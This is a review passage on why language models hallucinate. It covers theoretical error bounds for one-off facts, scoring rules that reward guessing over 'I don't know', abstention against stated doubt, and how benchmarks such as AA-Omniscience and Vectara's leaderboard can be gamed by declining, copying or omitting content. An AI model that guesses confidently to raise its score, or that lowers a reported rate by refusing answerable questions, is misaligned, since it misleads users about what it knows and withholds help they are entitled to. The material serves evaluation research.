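What a learner can identify depends on how much the labels reveal. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see pairs of strings and are told only that exactly one string in each pair is valid. If the valid list is either the odd numbers or the even numbers, the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on can't show which it is, but a single valid number would. When the data contain no errors, learners can identify strictly fewer lists from such pairs than from valid examples alone.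 Preference data are more informative than these pairs because they record which answer people chose, but they still don't label each answer as valid or invalid.

The experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Chaduvula and colleagues got better results with preferences corrected for factual accuracy than with ordinary ones, and Tang and colleagues improved their translation model with pairs that marked a specific output as a hallucination. Neither team measured how varied the outputs remained, so neither tested whether feedback preserves breadth.

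## Scoring that rewards guessing, and the choice between silence and stated doubt

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, whereas the impossibility theorem sets no minimum. The *Nature* paper, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, also offers an explanation for why models still make false statements after training meant to remove them. In this section, "hallucination" means a false statement, except where a study uses the word only for confident ones.

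### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a base model, which has learned only to predict text, learns birthdays from 1,000 mentions, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing's method estimates the chance that a new question, drawn in the same way, concerns someone whose birthday never appeared. The estimate is the share of examples that occurred exactly once, here 20%, because when many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all.

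The model can only guess the birthdays of those unseen people, and a guess is right one time in 365. If it answers questions about them as often as its training text did, it will be wrong on nearly 20% of all questions, even if the text contained no errors. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the first version of this result in 2023. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that respond to questions and can reply "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

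In the *Nature* version, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s = 0.20$, $\delta = 0$ and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With one million examples it is only about 0.08, so the round figure of 20% needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20%.

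Calibration here means that the model's probabilities match how often answers occur in the training text. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$, $\delta$ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would fit the text better.

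A model could therefore lower the bound by replying "I don't know" about every unseen person. If the training text would have given a date for all of them, $\delta$ would be about 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that a well-trained chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

The birthday bound is a special case of a link between writing and judging. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones, and use the model to sort them, accepting a statement if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. Then

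$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. Each false statement that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ when it writes, but a weight of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the sorting test, which explains the factor of two. True statements that the model rejects also lead to errors. A calibrated model has to give its low-probability statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. If false statements far outnumber true ones, most of that probability goes to false ones.

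These are lower bounds, and a model's error rate can be much higher. Few references appear only once in training text, because books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor fit between the model and the task may be the cause. Country capitals appear often in training text, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

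In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%.

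Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies. With T5-small and a one-off share of about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times late in training to make the model miscalibrated. Hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for particular facts held steady, whereas it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. With two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The experiments support the direction of the theorem but don't test the bound exactly. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model favor facts it has learned well. They warn that the model might then generate the repeated facts too often, which would reduce the breadth of its output.

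### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After learning to predict text, a chatbot goes through further training that can reduce these errors. Developers then judge the result with tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and declining to answer earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

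SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows the effect on two of the company's older models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong nearly four times as often. When the prompt told both models to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. Its original score was lower because it answered more cautiously, not because it had less knowledge.

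Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6. They argue that adding another hallucination test would not help much, because developers choose their data and methods by the main scores. A method that prevents errors by declining more often looks worse on those scores. This argument is plausible, but the paper documents no case of a developer rejecting a method for this reason.

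### A price for wrong answers

Schools have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

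For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points, and at 70% it is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20. At 75%, answering and staying silent have the same expected score. Giving 0.75 points for silence and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Luo and colleagues' rule for when to include a claim in a biography has the same form.

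No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's expansion matters less than misstating an elevator's capacity limit. They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question, and suggest adding them to the tests developers already care about.

To see how this would change incentives, they gave SimpleQA to four models from 2025, with and without a simple remedy. With the remedy, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting the published scores, which are rounded.

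| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many errors, but it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46.

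Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero, but the prompt ruled out declining in that condition, so they changed the second step to pick the better of the two answers. The result therefore provides little evidence about a remedy that works by declining.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of open rubrics, which is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Even a model that follows a stated penalty perfectly must still estimate the stakes in everyday use.

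### What silence costs

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". On this view, a model need not hallucinate, because it can always abstain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reply that abstaining is a good remedy only if a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. They conjecture that models may never do this well enough, in which case abstaining will also suppress many correct answers.

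Good calibration does not solve the problem, because a model's confidence can match how often it is right without showing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and 60 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but with a confidence threshold of 75%, it declines all 100 questions and withholds 60 correct answers. Suppose a second model can divide the same answers into 50 that are 90% likely to be right and 50 that are 30% likely. It is equally well calibrated, but it can answer the first 50, getting 45 right and five wrong. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it scores 45 − 15 = 30 points, while the first model scores zero.

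Researchers call this ability discrimination. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Yona and colleagues found values of 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

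On 1,000 questions, such a model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. If the 5% is a share of all questions, which fits the simulation's other figures best, it ends with 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 unanswered. It withholds 390 correct answers to avoid 200 errors, and 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. With a discrimination of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

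The SimpleQA results suggest that some models would lose fewer correct answers. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept only answers they gave twice, they avoided about two thirds of their errors and lost about 14% of their correct answers. Grok 4 lost about 27% for a similar reduction in errors. These reductions are smaller than the one in the simulation, though, and removing the remaining errors would probably lose more correct answers per error.

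The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Withholding 60 correct answers to prevent 40 wrong ones is the right choice if each wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. A penalty for wrong answers can determine when a model should make that trade, but only better knowledge, or a better ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, can reduce the number of correct answers it withholds for each error it prevents. Yona and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a remedy to show that it keeps more correct answers at the same error rate, because otherwise it may just make the model decline more often.

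### Too little memory to reject every falsehood

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a theoretical reason to expect models to be poor at telling facts from false claims. They count every claim outside the training data as false, so the model only has to recognize the facts it has seen. Even then, plausible false claims vastly outnumber facts, and the model has limited memory for information about the facts.

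Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and $\mu_N$ its distribution on false claims. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the least memory needed per fact is

$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x) \log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)} \text{ bits}$$

The more the two distributions differ, the more memory the model needs. They then ask which distributions make the best use of limited memory when training penalizes confidence with the usual logarithmic loss. The answer is surprising. Every fact gets the same high confidence, most false claims get zero, and a share $q$ of the false claims gets exactly the same confidence as the facts. With $b$ bits per fact,

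$$q = 2^{-b}$$

Suppose a model must recognize 10,000 real identification numbers among the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers. With 20 bits per fact, it accepts about one false number in a million, so about 9.5 million false numbers pass along with the 10,000 real ones. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of false ones that pass. No confidence threshold can help, because any threshold that rejects these false numbers also rejects every real one.

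A model can accept fewer false claims if its design allows it to forget some facts. When applied to accept-or-reject decisions, the formula implies that a model with 10 bits per fact that recognizes every fact must accept one false claim in 1,024. If it may reject half the facts, the limit falls to about one in four million. This makes the model much more reliable, but it loses half of what it could have recalled. Rejecting every false claim would take unlimited memory or a model that accepts nothing.

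Guo and Li trained small networks on random strings of letters, and the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as real ones, as the theorem predicts. They also adapted a pretrained model with two billion parameters to recognize random identification numbers and the numbers printed on books. The difference between its confidence on real and false numbers was within 14% to 22% of the theoretical optimum for its losses.

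The theory applies only to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, and it is hard to estimate how many bits a large model uses to store them. Guo and Li argue that the number can be far smaller than the model's size suggests, because grammar and reasoning use the same capacity. Their result supports Yona and colleagues' conjecture for models that rely on memory alone, but the limit does not apply to models that can look facts up.

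### Training a model to question its own answers

Better training can still improve discrimination. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained eight small models to check themselves before replying. The model drafts an answer, writes and answers a question that probes it, then answers the original question again. It replies if its two answers to the original question agree and declines otherwise.

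In one training example, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon came out. The model's draft names Eisenhower. The probing question asks who held office in the year the strip first appeared, and the model answers Truman. Its second answer is also Truman, which is correct, but it declines to answer because the method treats any disagreement, here with the draft, as a lack of knowledge.

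Training on such examples could teach the model to produce the false drafts as well as to check them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore masked the false steps, so they remain as context but the model isn't trained to imitate them. Goyal and Durrett similarly masked unsupported words in summaries.

The paper's abstract reports that the method reduced hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3%, with a loss of 0.4% to 5.7% in recall. The detailed results on TriviaQA show larger gains and losses. With masking, wrong answers fell by 32% to 76%, and the models kept 85% to 94% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. On HotpotQA, which they had not trained on, they kept 67% to 83%.

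The table uses the penalty rule from the *Nature* paper to weigh these gains and losses for Gemma-2-2B, per 100 TriviaQA questions.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 17.7 | −63.9 |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 46.6 | 13.2 | 46.6 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| Declines if repeated samples disagree | 50.0 | 16.4 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
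| Self-verification, no masking | 49.3 | 13.2 | 49.3 | 36.1 | 9.7 |
| Self-verification, false steps masked | 54.4 | 17.5 | 54.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 |

The original model scores highest if errors carry no penalty, masked self-verification scores highest at a penalty of 1, and the version without masking scores highest at a penalty of 3. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with 13.2 wrong answers, where self-verification gives 2.7 more correct answers, so it does more than make the model decline to answer. The improvement is modest, and it comes from small models answering short questions.

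### Stating doubt in words

Yona and colleagues propose that a model could give its answer with its level of confidence, instead of answering plainly or not at all. They call this faithful uncertainty, meaning that the doubt in the wording matches the model's own uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate that uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree. In the example with 100 answers at 60% confidence, readers would get all 60 correct answers, each marked as a guess. Hedging every answer equally would not help, because readers could not tell a strong answer from a weak one.

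This goal may be easier to reach than recognizing errors. To report that it is 60% sure, a model needs information about itself but not about which answers are true. Most models do this poorly today. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a training method that improves it. Yona co-wrote both papers.

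The model learns to attach a confidence number to each sentence, and earns a reward when the number is close to the agreement among its sampled answers. It also predicts what share of its numbers will match. If it predicts $\hat F$ and the true share is $F$, training computes

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

and multiplies the credit for an above-average match by $1 + Z$. A reply with a predicted share of 0.9 and a true share of 0.8 has its credit multiplied by 1.99. If the true share were 0.2, the multiplier would be 1.51. A second model then rewrites the reply, turning the numbers into phrases of doubt that suit the reader.

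Across ten sets of questions, the score for how well the wording matched the model's uncertainty (1 is perfect) rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to bring out honest doubt. Accuracy rose too, from 31% to 41% for Llama, whose reward also covered correctness, and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Without the self-prediction step, the numerical version of the score was 0.77 instead of 0.84 for Llama and 0.51 instead of 0.83 for Qwen.

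But even after training, Llama answered only 41% of the questions correctly. Yona and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, would no longer call a suitably hedged error a hallucination. A wrong date is still wrong after "I think", however, and somebody may copy it without the "I think". Kalai and colleagues note that withholding low-confidence answers may be better, particularly from people who ignore warnings.

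Having a model express doubt only when its answers are uncertain also fails to flag errors that it repeats consistently. If it gives the same wrong birthday every time, it will accurately report high confidence in that answer. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them. Chakrabarti's results on snowballing suggest that they may be common in long texts.

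Whether hedging is better than silence depends on what readers do with the hedge. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a plain wrong answer loses 3, and silence earns 0. At 60% confidence, 100 plain answers score 60 − 120 = −60. If hedges lead people to check the answers, and a wrong answer then loses only 1 point, the score is 60 − 40 = 20. If people ignore the hedges, it stays at −60. Raters in Liu and colleagues' study strongly preferred its hedges to those from an earlier method for naturalness and helpfulness, but the study did not test whether the hedges improved people's decisions. Few people open a chatbot's references, which is a reason to doubt that hedges would lead many to check.

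Hedging therefore looks best for low-stakes questions and for people who will check the answer, such as researchers looking for leads. Silence is safer when someone may act on the answer at once, as with a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess", but their own scoring only classes answers as right, wrong or declined. Test designers would have to measure how often readers believe hedged errors before they could score them fairly.

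## What current models do

Several companies publish hallucination rates for new AI models. A low rate may mean that a model makes few errors, but on some tests a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer, leaving out information or copying the source. In this section, a hallucination is unsupported content if the test supplies a source, and a wrong answer if it doesn't.

### Summaries checked against their articles

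Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summarization since 2023. By 2025 its original set of 1,000 articles had become too easy to separate the best models. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open software, keeps a copy of the ranking from that August. These were the top six:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Articles summarized | Average length in words |
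|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.8% | 99.7% | 62 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 80 |
| Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73 |

The model with the lowest hallucination rate also wrote the longest summaries, so brevity does not explain its lead. Kimi K2 refused to summarize more than one article in ten, and the hallucination rate excludes refusals. Its rate is 0.4 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but it produced a summary without a detected hallucination for 88.5% of all the articles, compared with 99.3% for Gemini.

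In late 2025 Vectara switched to a harder, private set of 7,731 articles on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara prompts the model to use only information in the passage, to infer nothing and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length. The model must reply with a fixed sentence if it can't summarize the text. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

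Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new set, especially for long or complex articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Models that reason before answering did worse. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. These models are now about a year old or older, and their successors may do better.

The ban on inference may be one reason for the poor results, since a reasoning model may add a sensible conclusion to its summary that the detector could count as unsupported. But reasoning is not always a handicap. o3-mini-high also reasons, and it had one of the lowest hallucination rates on the earlier articles. Wide knowledge does not guarantee a faithful summary either. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA.

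Vectara publishes each model's answer rate, which limits the advantage of refusing to summarize articles. It also left models that summarized fewer than 95% of the articles out of its launch chart of the best performers. A model could still gain a lot within that limit. If it would hallucinate on 8% of the articles but refused 5% of the total, all from that 8%, its published rate would fall to 3/95, or 3.2%, slightly better than the leader's. In practice, models are unlikely to identify their failures so precisely, though that ability would be useful.

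The leaderboard does less to discourage copying and omission. BBC articles in XSum average 431 words, and for an article of that length the 20% limit allows 86 words, enough to copy the first few sentences. The leaderboard has no minimum length and no score for including the main points. Average summary length is only a rough sign of omission, because a long summary can still leave out main points.

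The detector may also be unreliable. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that trained detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. Durmus and colleagues found that two older detectors favored copied text. If HHEM has the same bias, copying would raise a model's score more than its effect on accuracy justifies. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results because its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranks fifth in the August table.

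FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind test of answers based on a supplied document, disqualifies replies that do not answer the request, so a model can't earn credit for faithfulness by refusing. A reply that copies a passage from the document could still score well if it answers the question.

### What AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate means

A widely quoted figure for questions without a source comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test is designed to measure how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

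Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator of $h$ excludes correct answers, so $h$ is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a model has accuracy $a$, meaning it answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly, then it answers a share $h(1-a)$ incorrectly.

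A model with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of those failures were wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore made up 37% of all its responses, and the other 6% were partial or declined. Reading the 86% as the share of all responses that were wrong would overstate the errors more than twofold.

Hallucination rates are easily misreported. A news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), cited this test as showing that Google's model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a rate of 11%, with 58% accuracy. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4%, so the report may have confused the two. Carbon's 11% is a share of the 42% of questions it did not answer correctly, so its wrong answers make up 4.6% of all questions.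 The reported 4.2% is therefore closer to Carbon's overall share of wrong answers than to its hallucination rate. If the hallucination rate were 4.2%, only 1.8% of Carbon's responses would be wrong.

The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With that score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, we can calculate the other. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. Since 32% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%.

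| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

The Gemini models ran at their "high" reasoning setting and the Claude models at "max". The figures come from rounded scores, so most can be off by about a point, and Fable's hallucination rate can be off by several.

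### How much of a low rate is silence?

Argon gave no complete answer to half of the questions. Not answering clearly accounts for part of its low rate, but the answers it did give were also very reliable. Excluding partial answers, about 96% were correct, compared with 76% for Fable.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 10 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Argon gives 10 fewer correct answers than Carbon and about 2.5 fewer wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a correct one does good, as it might if the question is about a drug dose. The net score gives the harm and the good equal weight, which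 puts Carbon well ahead and Argon level with Fable.

Argon may also decline some questions that it could answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model answered 50% of questions correctly on the original version of the test, five points fewer than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Yet Argon scored 53 on the company's general index of ability, while the older model scored 30. Argon's lower score on the test could instead mean that it has learned fewer of these facts. Making it guess on every question would help to distinguish the two explanations, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

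On the same original test, GPT-6 Astra and Argon had similar net scores, 43 and 42, despite very different hallucination rates. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so about 19% of its responses were wrong. Argon had a hallucination rate of 15%, and 7.5% of its responses were wrong.

Part of Argon's improvement from 15% to 4% came from changes to the test. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, added others, and revised ones that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same Argon model answered 7.5% of all questions wrong on the old version and about 2% on the new one. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A plausible explanation is that when a model seldom guesses, faulty questions account for many of its few errors. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly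 comparable.

Memorization of the published questions is less of a concern. Across the 86 models tested when the new version came out, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### When a better model gets a worse rate

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. The net score is a better measure here because the same model would score zero, the middle of a scale from −100 to 100.

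The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Fable declined or only partially answered 10% of questions. Suppose it learned the answers to half of these. It would then answer 73% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and would decline or partially answer the other 5%. Its wrong answers would be the same as before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% (22/32) to 81% (22/27).

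This matters because the rate counts toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a general score out of 100. According to the methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes, AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points:

$$\text{points} = 10a + 5(1-h)$$

For Fable this comes to 6.8 + 1.56 = 8.4. After learning the additional answers, it would get 7.3 + 0.93 = 8.2. It would lose points despite knowing more and making no new mistakes, while its net score would rise from 46 to 51.

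Kalai and colleagues wanted the scores that developers already care about to penalize wrong answers, and this index does. That is an improvement, but using the net score would be better. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 expert questions that is worth another 10 points and counts only correct answers, so guessing can't lower a model's score on it.

AA-Omniscience tests models on each question separately, so it doesn't show whether an early error leads to later ones. The HalluHard benchmark is closer to an ordinary conversation because it has follow-up turns after its 950 opening questions.

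### Tests that also require a complete answer

People often use models to work through long documents, where leaving out a fact can be as harmful as inventing one. Some newer tests penalize both.

Harvey LAB-AA uses 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal software company. Models produce documents from a set of files, and three AI judges check each document against a list of requirements. A task's score is the share of judges that find the work meets every requirement. The test also checks the work against its source files, and any material hallucination reduces the score to zero. A refusal also scores zero, as does a careful document that all three judges find incomplete.

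This rule prevents a model from trading one fault for the other, but the final score doesn't show which fault occurred. A memo that omits a deadline stated in the files and one that cites an invented clause can both score zero. The rule also depends on what counts as "material", so minor unsupported details may not lower the score.

MLCR-AA tests models on long medical records, like those that staff review when handling insurance claims. An answer passes if at least two of three AI judges find it complete and free of statements that contradict the record. This rule is weaker than requiring the record to support every statement. If a record does not mention allergies, an invented penicillin allergy might pass because nothing contradicts it. In the terms used for summaries, the rule targets intrinsic hallucinations and can miss extrinsic ones. With only 60 questions, each asked three times,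 small differences between models may be due to chance.

Other document tests focus on whether the answer contains what it should. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and its main score counts only attempts that meet every requirement, so omitting one required item fails the attempt. Each task has about 13 requirements, so a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about half the time. The judge is given the task, the answer and one requirement at a time, but not the source document. It can catch an error in something the requirements cover, but it cannot check additional claims against the source.

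AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, has a similar weakness. Its 91 tasks imitate office projects with thousands of files. The AI judge that checks the requirements sees the finished work but not the external files it cites. It is instructed to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an item merely because it can't check a source. An invented citation with a convincing title and page number could therefore pass. The judge would still catch a wrong number if a requirement specified the figure from the files.

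In September, Argon met 65% of AA-Briefcase's requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded at that point, even though it declined many questions on AA-Omniscience. Evidently, it could be cautious about remembered facts and still include required material when it had files to work from. Its work ranked lower on presentation.

### Which scores measure the trade-off

The following table compares how each score treats responses that are easy to keep free of errors.

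| Score | If the model declines | If it leaves out important content | If it adds unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's hallucination rate | Not counted, but the answer rate is public | No penalty | Counts as a hallucination if detected |
| FACTS Grounding | Disqualified | Disqualified if the request goes unanswered | Fails |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Same as a wrong answer | A partial answer earns nothing | No extra penalty for a wrong answer |
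| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Rate goes down | A partial answer lowers the rate | A wrong answer raises the rate |
| AA-Omniscience net score | Zero | Zero for a partial answer | Minus one for a wrong answer |
| GDP.pdf | Fails | Fails if a requirement covers it | May pass |
| MLCR-AA | Fails | Fails | May pass unless it contradicts the record |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Fails | Fails if a requirement covers it | Zero if material |

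The net score comes closest to measuring the whole trade-off for short answers from memory, as does Harvey LAB-AA for work based on documents. FACTS Grounding prevents a model from scoring well by not answering, but a reply can answer a request and still omit useful detail. Vectara's hallucination rate needs to be read alongside its answer rate and a measure of content, but the leaderboard has no measure of content. None of these scores measures copying, so they can't show whether a model stays faithful to a source when it has to reword it.

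Accuracy alone can mislead in the other direction. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, as measured by accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so the ranking would be the same whether the models declined the questions they couldn't answer or invented answers to them.
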